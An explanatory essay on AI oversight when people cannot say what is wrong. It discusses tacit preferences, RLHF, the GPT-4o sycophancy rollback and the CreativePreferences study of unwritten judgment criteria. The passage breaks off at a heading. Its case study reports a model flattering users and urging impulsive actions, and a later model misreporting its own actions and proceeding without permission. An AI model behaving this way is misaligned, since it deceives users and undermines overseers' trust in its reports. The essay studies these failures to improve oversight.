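# Oversight when people cannot yet say what is wrong

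## What oversight asks people to say

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system does and changing it when it goes wrong. The system's principal is the person or body it acts for. A correction is any signal from the principal meant to change what the system does, from a page of instructions to a press of the stop button. Most methods of collecting corrections require the principal to say, in some form, what is wrong, which people often cannot do.

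Suppose the director of a small charity asks an assistant to draft a letter turning down a donor's gift. The draft is polite, accurate, and about the right length. She reads it twice and types "this isn't right". When the assistant asks what she would like to change, she feels uneasy about the letter but can't say what seems wrong with it.

### Four steps in a correction

A full correction has four steps. She would notice that something is wrong, then locate it, perhaps in the second paragraph or in the tone of the whole letter. She would then name the problem, which is that the letter sounds relieved, and say what to do instead, such as thanking the donor properly before refusing. So far she has only noticed. People can also skip steps. An editor who replaces a sentence with a better one has located a fault and repaired it, but may never find a name for what was wrong with the original.

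Oversight methods differ in how many of these steps they require. Written instructions and principles require the most, because the person writing them has to foresee a fault, name it and prescribe the remedy before any output exists. In training from written principles, developers write a list, and a language model drafts answers, criticises its drafts against the list and revises them. The developers then train the model on the revisions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, constitutional AI, as building on a model's existing ability to approximate human judgments about right and wrong. The model locates the faults and rewrites the drafts, but the people who wrote the list still had to name the faults. Criteria, also called rubrics, are written standards for judging outputs point by point. They put a similar burden on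 the people who write them, and experiments have measured how much they leave out.

In a critique, a person writes down what is wrong with a finished output. The system then revises the output, or developers use the critique in training. The critic must notice, locate and name the fault but can leave the system to fix it.

Pairwise comparison requires people to say much less. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one without giving a reason. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output, and then adjust the assistant so that its outputs score higher. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

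Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is "Boltzmann rationality". For two outputs A and B, it puts the chance that a person picks A at

exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where r is the score and β measures how reliably people pick the higher-scoring output. When β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. With β at 1, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training runs the formula backwards, looking for the scores that make the observed picks most probable.

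A person choosing between two outputs only has to notice a difference. They also have less to explain about what to do instead, because the output they choose is an example of it. The charity director might say "that one" as soon as she sees another draft. But if both drafts sound relieved, her choice will provide no information about the fault.

To give a bare stop command, a person only has to notice that something is wrong. The command halts the system but doesn't show where the fault lies or what would be better. Researchers have modeled it formally as the off-switch game.

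### Why the words do not come

The director's silence could have several causes, and a follow-up question helps with only some of them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about product research, where the right intervention depends on which human limitation is involved.

A person may have a tacit preference, one that guides her judgment but that she cannot put into words. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose best-known line is "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling. A rider can keep her balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. People similarly recognise a familiar face, though any description they could give of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on the parts of a thing to attend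 to the whole, and cannot rely on a part and attend to it at the same time. For example, someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound stops noticing its meaning.

In one experiment he cites, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at a subject and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subject soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones they were, he named the wrong ones. This should worry anyone who relies on direct questions, because the director might likewise give a sincere answer that has little to do with what bothered her.

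Recognition works better than description in such cases. Polanyi reports that the British police had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, picking the eyes, lips and chin that came closest. The likeness was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about. So when a preference is tacit, the assistant does better to show whole alternative letters than to ask for adjectives. Polanyi also thought that studying the parts can deepen understanding, provided the person then goes back to the whole.

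Perhaps the director has never refused a gift before and has no view yet on how to do it. She then has an unformed preference, which may take shape once she sees some options or learns more about the donor. De Freitas and colleagues list the same problem among the obstacles to consumer research, noting that people cannot articulate preferences for products they have never encountered and that they construct many preferences in context. The assistant can again show her several letters. These would help her find a tacit preference she already had, but here they help form a new one, so the choice and order of letters can steer her. The assistant should offer drafts that really differ, explain what each would commit her to, and treat her first pick as provisional.

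An assistant that skips this work can invent a preference for a person who neither held it nor came to it by her own judgment. Suppose the assistant decides from her silence that she likes a warmer tone, stores that as a fact about her, and writes warm letters from then on. She may get used to them. Her later satisfaction would then prove little because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a test of only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people come to want.

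Sometimes people cannot say what is wrong because nobody around them has the concept they need. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) calls the resulting harm hermeneutical injustice and traces it to unequal relations of power. Her central example is Carmita Wood, who left her job after a professor sexually harassed her, before the term "sexual harassment" existed. When Wood claimed unemployment insurance, she had to give a reason for leaving. She gave "personal reasons", and officials denied the claim. Women who had taken up the matter later came up with the term while planning a public meeting, because they needed a name for the problem in the advertisements. Fricker considers such a gap an injustice only if it results from shutting some group out of the making of shared concepts, a condition that other philosophers dispute.

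The missing term came from a group of people working on the problem together. More questions from the insurance office would not have produced it, and neither would a form with more boxes, because whoever designed the boxes lacked the concept too. An organisation that collects complaints about an AI system could do something similar by keeping the unexplained ones in the users' own words and letting people with similar complaints compare them. Sorting each complaint into the nearest existing category would repeat the "personal reasons" mistake on a larger scale.

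A fault can also go unnoticed. The letter might thank the donor for an earlier gift that he made to another charity. The director reads past the error without unease, so if asked what is wrong, she would say the letter looks fine. Only a check that does not depend on her reaction, such as a second reader or a search of the charity's records, will catch it. Comparisons don't solve this, because if she picks this letter over a clumsier but accurate one, the data will record a preference for the letter with the error.

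### Can preferences stand in for values?

Comparisons seem like the natural tool for a principal who cannot explain her judgment, and much research on aligning AI with human values treats preferences as enough. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 94 papers in that field, most of which never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, and they start from how little a preference contains. Mathematically, it is an ordering of two options. The ordering is the same whether someone is disposed to choose one option, likes it, or has judged it better after careful thought. A value such as helpfulness has far more structure. To judge whether an act was helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act advanced it. On this account, people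 construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a record of their choices leaves out the reasons, which are needed when a new case comes up. If the director picks the longer of two letters, she may have wanted more gratitude or more explanation, and the next letter depends on which it was.

A single score also forces every value onto one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. A pair of scores cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Preferences also change over time. The judgments that RLHF collects are usually narrow, such as how well a response follows its instructions, so they are a weak guide outside the setting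 in which people gave them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with standards that fit its role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

Research on cultural values supports part of the argument. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) gathered value surveys and answers to concrete questions from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In one case, a participant from Singapore and another from China both supported holding media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. A dataset containing only their answers would show agreement, but the Singaporean participant cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant cared about social harm and public order.

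Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people directly for their value priorities. When participants selected and ranked the values behind an answer, a language model acting as judge found the answer consistent with those values 95.3% of the time. This is a good result for people who can state their priorities, but it is less helpful for people who can't. Even when a stated reason fits an answer, it may not be what produced the answer.

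Defenders of preference-based methods can grant most of this. Their best reply is that preferences are evidence about values and need not be mistaken for the values themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that in RLHF as developers actually use it, preferences "merely serve as data" from which machines learn an approximation of standards like harmlessness. They also accept learned scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Gaps in a person's preferences do not invalidate the rest. *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, a philosophical treatment of choice theory, maintains that incomplete preferences are still preferences, and engineers can represent the gaps by using several scores instead of one.

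The reply is stronger if choosing captures judgments that would be lost in stating them, and some evidence from legal work suggests that it does. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. A language model had written the answers from prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. On some tasks a lawyer scored each answer against a rubric written by legal experts, and on others the lawyer picked the better of two answers. The researchers then pooled the judgments on each task. The picks matched the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Picking was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring.

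Some of that advantage may reflect length rather than quality, because the better answers also tended to be longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to reverse which was longer and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the picks' advantage over chance is associated with length, although a thorough legal answer may need more words. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) also objects that the prompts moved every dimension of quality up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat, and a rubric records those differences.

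Pooling also makes the picks look more accurate. Individual picks favoured the better answer 67% of the time, against 54% for individual rubric scores. When many lawyers judge the same task, their errors can average out, but the charity director is judging one letter alone.

The reply is therefore a good argument for collecting choices, especially where experts struggle to write down what they know. It does not answer the worry about new cases, because a choice, unlike a rubric, cannot show why an answer lost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiating standards instead, but someone has to put the standards into words before people can negotiate them. Negotiation might have helped Carmita Wood, since a group can coin the term that one person lacks. It would help the director less, who still cannot say what is wrong with the letter.

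## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: testers who said the model felt off

Companies that release AI assistants can face the charity director's problem on a far larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

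OpenAI published its fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2, four days after the rollback began.

### A reward for being liked

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. The last stage of training for an update is reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, with scores that combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

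The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users give these ratings deliberately, unlike implicit feedback such as rephrasing a request, but the ratings don't include reasons. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may give one because an answer helped them or just because it pleased them.

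User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the ratings have 30%, the frank answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If the weights shift to 55% and 45%, the flattering answer scores 0.125 points higher.

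The thumbs data were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI said in an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

### Four kinds of review

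Before launch, OpenAI reviewed the new version in four ways. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches.

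OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. Experienced model designers also talked with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, but were also supposed to use their own taste and judgment.

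The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

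These good A/B results should have reassured OpenAI less than they did, because it had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then tested it partly by counting thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well in both training and testing. Only the expert testers could have objected to something that users enjoyed.

### How much the testers had put into words

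According to OpenAI, some testers were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Of the four steps of a correction, they had noticed a fault and roughly located it. Some also said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, which expresses little more than unease. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

Unlike in Carmita Wood's case, a word for the problem already existed, which was "sycophancy". The Model Spec already discouraged it, and people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, yet no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. A tester who felt uneasy about the tone therefore had no sycophancy score to compare the feeling with.

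Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe testers who could say more about what was wrong. A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. One member said the team had found HH off, and the reporters describe the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

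The two accounts can be reconciled. The channel may have been part of the wider discussion that OpenAI acknowledges, separate from what testers wrote in their reviews of HH. Employees who spoke to reporters months later may also have remembered their objections as clearer than they were. But the lesson of the case depends on which account is right. If OpenAI's is, the testers could not name the fault, and the company needed a way to act on unease. A clearer description would not have helped if the testers had already named the fault, because the decision-makers trusted the metrics more than the testers.

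OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users.

### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Within a weekend, users were complaining that ChatGPT lavished praise on them, a problem that, by OpenAI's account, the testers had not named. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

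By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its review, the company called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

The rollback did not get rid of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version. If the testers were comparing HH with a model that already flattered people, that may partly explain why HH had felt only "slightly" off. Unease is often a reaction to change, so people may not feel it when a fault builds up over several updates.

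### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its May review, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release. Its most demanding promise was to formally treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when metrics such as A/B tests looked good.

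In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

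This is a real change from early 2025, when the company's deception tests did not usually block anything. But it does not settle whether OpenAI would act on unexplained unease, because OpenAI had identified and measured the faults in this case. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

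In another incident, OpenAI employees noticed a model's strange affinity for goblins before its release. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, they noticed it immediately when the company began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI had already removed a reward signal that favoured such creatures, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Again, the employees could easily say what was odd, and much less was at stake than with sycophancy.

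None of these accounts describes OpenAI holding back a model with good metrics because testers had a feeling they could not explain. Such a decision might never become public, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that the company broke its promise. But OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to favour usage figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

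### When unease should block a launch

OpenAI's review does not include how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about nearly every update, their unease about HH was weak evidence of a problem, and the later failure does not by itself show that the company should have listened to them.

An illustrative calculation helps show when blocking would make sense. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the numbers would be as follows.

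| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testers uneasy | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Testers not uneasy | 40 | 765 | 805 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Testers are uneasy about 195 updates, of which 60 are faulty, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 31% chance of being faulty. Blocking all 195 would prevent 60 faulty launches but needlessly delay 135 sound updates. This is worthwhile if a faulty launch does more than 2.25 times (135/60) as much harm as a needless delay. If delaying a faulty update also counts as a harm, the threshold rises to 3.25 times (195/60).

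When testers are not uneasy, the chance of a fault is only about 5%, and blocking the launch is worthwhile only if a faulty launch would do more than 19 times as much harm as a needless delay. On these numbers, the decision to launch should depend on whether testers are uneasy if the ratio of these harms is between 2.25 and about 19. For an update that reaches hundreds of millions of people, some of whom rely on the chatbot in a crisis, a ratio above 2.25 seems easy to defend.

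The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 2% of updates are faulty, an update that gets an uneasy report has a 7.5% chance of being faulty, and the break-even ratio rises to 12.25. If testers instead feel uneasy about half of all sound updates, with the other original assumptions unchanged, the chance is 12% and the ratio is 7.5.

The calculation leaves out OpenAI's good A/B results. Suppose that 90% of sound updates get good results but only 45% of faulty ones do, whether or not testers are uneasy. A good result would then lower the chance of a fault from 31% to 18% and raise the break-even ratio to 4.5. That adjustment would be fair for many kinds of fault, but not for sycophancy, because users may rate a flattering model as highly as a sound one, or higher. If faulty and sound updates do equally well in A/B tests, the chance of a fault stays at 31% after a good result.

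### What hospitals know about nurses' worry

Many hospitals already treat unexplained unease as a reason to act, letting a nurse call an emergency team because she is worried about a patient, even if the patient's vital signs have not crossed any threshold. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, examined 4,634 calls at a large private hospital in Brazil. Worry alone prompted 1,263 of them, and 40% of those patients went on to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone had prompted the call. The lower figure could mean that early calls prevented some transfers or that the patients were less ill, and the study does not show which. A standard warning score taken six hours before the call was about the same in both groups, so it would not have distinguished the patients who worried the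 nurses.

Those figures were collected after the event and cover only patients for whom somebody called. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, guarded better against hindsight. Nurses in four units at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, rated their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and updated the rating when it changed. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 of them, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the others.

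Neither study isolates intuition. Gentil and colleagues define worry as clinical reasoning combined with intuition, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues could not separate the two. A worried nurse may have good reasons, but the hospital does not require her to state them before help comes.

OpenAI's testers may be less accurate than nurses, who see many patients and often find out within hours whether they were right. That kind of practice makes a person's unease worth trusting, but five major updates in a year give a tester few chances to learn. OpenAI could measure its testers' accuracy by having them record any unease before they see A/B results, then comparing the records with what happens after launch.

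A nurse's call also commits the hospital to much less than blocking a launch would commit OpenAI to. In the Brazilian hospital, the call brings an intensive care doctor to the bedside within five minutes, and the doctor then decides what to do. Unease about a model could trigger a short investigation in the same way. In the illustrative calculation, at the break-even ratio of 2.25, launching and blocking each do an average harm equal to 0.69 needless delays per uneasy report. A check that does a tenth as much harm as a needless delay and exposes half of the faults would bring that average down to about 0.45. Given the testers' concern about tone, the obvious check in April 2025 was a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

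## CreativePreferences and EvalGen: judgments that written criteria miss

A sycophancy test can only look for a fault that somebody has already named. Developers now train many models on scores from written criteria, but this training can only work as well as the criteria capture what people care about. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much the criteria leave out.

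The CreativePreferences dataset holds 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as likes and citations. The judgments come from gatekeepers, such as conferences accepting papers, from editors or juries picking a few winners, and from crowds voting. The researchers collected decisions that people had already made for their own purposes, rather than asking for ratings. They then set 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting from a story's text whether readers upvoted it. The comparisons between fields use the 28 tasks that have results for every model needed.

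### Three ways to predict a judgment

The researchers compare three models on each task. The first uses only programs, which can check whether a code change passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged. The second adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning", which a language model judge applies to each text. The third, the full model, learns directly from the texts and people's decisions about them, so nobody has to specify the relevant qualities. It can also use the scores on the written criteria where they help.

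The measure of success is the AUC. Given one text that people favoured and one that they did not, it is the chance that a model scores the favoured text higher. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Two quantities follow from it:

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

written share = [AUC(programs and criteria) − 0.5] / [AUC(full model) − 0.5]

For stories on a Reddit writing forum, programs reach an accuracy of 0.609, programs and criteria together reach 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. The articulability gap is the difference between the last two, 0.127. Guessing would score 0.5, so the written share of the full model's improvement over guessing is 0.165/0.292, or 57%.

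Even the full model can miss a lot of human judgment. At one machine learning conference, the average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicts the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. A written share of 100% would mean only that the criteria do as well as this model.

### How the researchers tested the gap

A gap could appear because nobody looked hard enough for criteria. Spangher and colleagues had language models read texts with their outcomes and propose what might separate successes from failures. The models then examined texts whose outcomes the current criteria predicted wrongly and proposed more. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They turned each criterion into both a program and a question for the judge, improved the wording, and kept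 the criteria that predicted best. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and gains were levelling off at about 0.668. A better judge would probably not have helped much, since combining seven judges added at most 0.005 on the two tasks where they tried it.

The full model could also predict success from cues unrelated to quality, such as an answer's position on the page of a question site, which helps to predict its votes. To look for such cues, the researchers scrambled the words of each text, because a criterion meant to measure plot should stop working on scrambled stories. They also checked whether each criterion still predicted success among texts of similar length or from the same period, and had a language model judge whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To test these checks, they added a footnote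 mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The checks detected the mark even when a criterion described it as a point of comic craft.

The researchers deleted each cue they found from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or statistically subtracted its effect from the model's score. Subtracting 70 cues on the story task lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the written criteria. But only 3 of the 13 full models tested this way stayed above the criteria. Spangher and colleagues consider the subtraction too harsh because it removes real quality along with the cue. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. Their objection is fair, but it leaves the results for the other ten tasks uncertain. The published percentages match the scores before subtraction. With the lower score, the written criteria's share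 for stories rises from 57% to about 70%.

To estimate the value of criteria that the search had missed, the researchers borrowed a method from ecology called capture-recapture. If most of the animals in the latest traps belong to species that nobody has recorded, many more species are probably still out there. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on what the missing criteria could add:

value still to find ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

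Here G is the AUC the search has gained so far, and μ is the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new. For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add no more than about 0.009.

The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria early. The researchers tested it by pretending to stop a search partway and checking whether later gains stayed under the bound. According to a note in the paper, the bound held at all 30 stopping points, but in the appendix's detailed table it held at only 18, with two more borderline. Most of the failures came early in a search, and the bound held at 13 of the 16 stopping points from the third round on. Criteria from other published search methods were also useful. When Spangher and colleagues added these criteria and the bound, the average unwritten share across 13 tasks fell from 38% to 21%.

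Together, these corrections shrink the gap for stories from 0.127 to 0.025. The extra criteria and the bound raise the highest score that written criteria could achieve to 0.712, compared with the full model's lower score of 0.737. For predicting how often other researchers cite a paper, the same strict comparison leaves a gap of 0.007. Both corrections deliberately favor a smaller gap, so the true gaps are probably larger. A gap for stories is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

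### Which fields resist writing

The table gives one task from each field, using the published scores.

| Field | Outcome | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Written share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Journalism | Editors place an article prominently | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Coding | Users upvote an answer | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Mathematics | The asker accepts an answer | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
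| Law and policy | An agency responds to a comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Humour | Readers upvote a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Academic research | Researchers cite a paper often | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Fiction | Readers upvote a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The unwritten share can differ a lot between tasks in the same field. It reaches 28% for whether maintainers accept a code change and 26% for votes on mathematical answers, although developers often treat code and mathematics as fields where a program can determine what is right. Programs that checked the correctness of mathematical answers hardly predicted which one the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Among correct answers, an asker may well prefer one she can follow.

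The paper describes humour in two ways that seem to conflict. Its introduction lists humour among three fields where written criteria capture only 61–85% of the predictable preference, but also calls it highly articulable, and a footnote adds that jokes can be explained in words. The detailed results fit both descriptions. Across the five humour tasks, the written criteria capture between 68% and 96%, with a median of 85%, the top of the introduction's range. Programs capture much less, with a median of 30% of what the full model predicts, or 34% of what the written criteria capture. The paper gives these two figures in different places.

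The footnote still goes too far. The two strongest criteria for jokes were "virality/shareability" and "misdirection/reveal". Someone can write down that a good joke is shareable without knowing what makes it so, which names the judgment without explaining it. The judge model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. This is partly useful to an overseer. The charity director might get useful results from a criterion as vague as "sounds gracious" if the judge model applies it much as she would.

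### More judges, or more kinds of judge

Written criteria captured the picks of editors and juries best and crowd votes worst. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people behind each decision (rank correlation 0.46 across the 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group shares but that change too often for anyone to write down.

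The CreativePreferences appendix gives two reasons for caution when comparing the number of voters with the gap. In crowd tasks, the number of voters often defines success, so the comparison is partly circular. In the other tasks, the number mostly restates the distinction between one editor, a few reviewers and a crowd.

Large crowds may also mix groups that have different standards. In one test, the researchers predicted which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit forums. With a single set of weights for all four forums, the programs and criteria reached an AUC of only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers set the weights separately for each forum, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837, which closed most of the gap. The criteria could express each forum's standards, but their importance differed between forums. Separate models for subgroups did not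 close the gap on eight other tasks, so mixed standards cannot be the general explanation. A company that finds its users' complaints hard to describe should still check whether it has combined groups with different standards.

### What the gap might be

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds, in Polanyi's sense or Collins's. They measured how far one kind of model falls short of another and ruled out other explanations one at a time. No specialist wrote a rubric for the study, and a specialist's rubric might capture more than the ones they collected or generated.

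Part of the gap may come from familiarity with a field. Whether a paper attracts citations depends on what others are publishing, which a judge cannot see when reading one paper against a list of criteria. When the researchers gave the criteria model information about how similar papers had fared, they closed 46% of the gap for citations, but the same kind of help made no difference for jokes. An overseer could supply this kind of knowledge by showing the judge comparable cases, without improving the wording of the criteria.

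The researchers also asked two people what texts with large gaps had in common, and their answers included clear writing, twists and novelty. But when the researchers tried to turn these answers and other descriptions of the gap into criteria, no attempt closed more than 0.025 of it. A criterion such as "has a twist" doesn't cover whether the twist works.

### What happens when criteria do the choosing

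A gap in prediction matters more once someone uses the criteria to choose. The researchers took groups of texts, such as several answers to one question, from which people had picked favourites. The full model and the criteria model then each picked a winner from each group. When they disagreed, the full model matched people's choices more often, by 1.5 to 1 for stories and 4.4 to 1 for citations.

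The researchers then tried this on new text, using a pool of human responses and 18 responses to each prompt from three language models. On average, the response that the full model ranked first was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the response that the criteria model ranked first was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by written criteria therefore loses more of the unwritten preference than choosing by the full model loses of the written one. This makes sense because the full model can pick up much of what the criteria measure, while the criteria model does not measure what they leave out. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked first a dialogue-heavy scene with top marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model ranked first a quiet first-person account with the opposite scores.

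Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Their evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests, because they did not ask people which of the new texts they preferred and have not yet trained a model on either set of scores. Training might widen the difference, since it optimizes for a high score much more strongly than choosing among a couple of dozen texts does.

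### Can an overseer use a score without reasons?

If written criteria miss part of what people want, an obvious remedy is to use the full model instead. The charity director could use a model trained on letters that she and her colleagues had approved. It would score ten new drafts, and she would read only the best two, without having to explain anything.

When the model is wrong, its score doesn't show why. It might mark a draft down for its tone, or for not mentioning the annual fundraising dinner, which most approved letters happened to mention. On the story task, the 70 spurious cues accounted for about a fifth of the full model's advantage over guessing, and finding that out took a team of researchers with thousands of examples. A bad written criterion is much easier to catch and remove, because the director can read it.

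A model trained directly on people's judgments also reproduces the ones they would take back on reflection. For OpenAI's GPT-4o update, written criteria against sycophancy would have been a better guide than a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though they would have predicted those ratings less well.

The full model seems more useful for raising an alarm than for making the decision. When it disagrees sharply with the criteria about an output, a person should look, much as a doctor comes to the bedside when a nurse is worried. Spangher and colleagues suggest relying on criteria where the gap is small and leaving more of the work to people where it is large. But their results show that a small gap can still lead to more wrong picks. On the mathematics site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, yet relying on criteria raised the rate of wrong picks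 by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only about 1 point for votes. The effect of a gap depends on how close the candidates are, so an overseer should check actual choices as well as the average gap.

### EvalGen: finding criteria by grading

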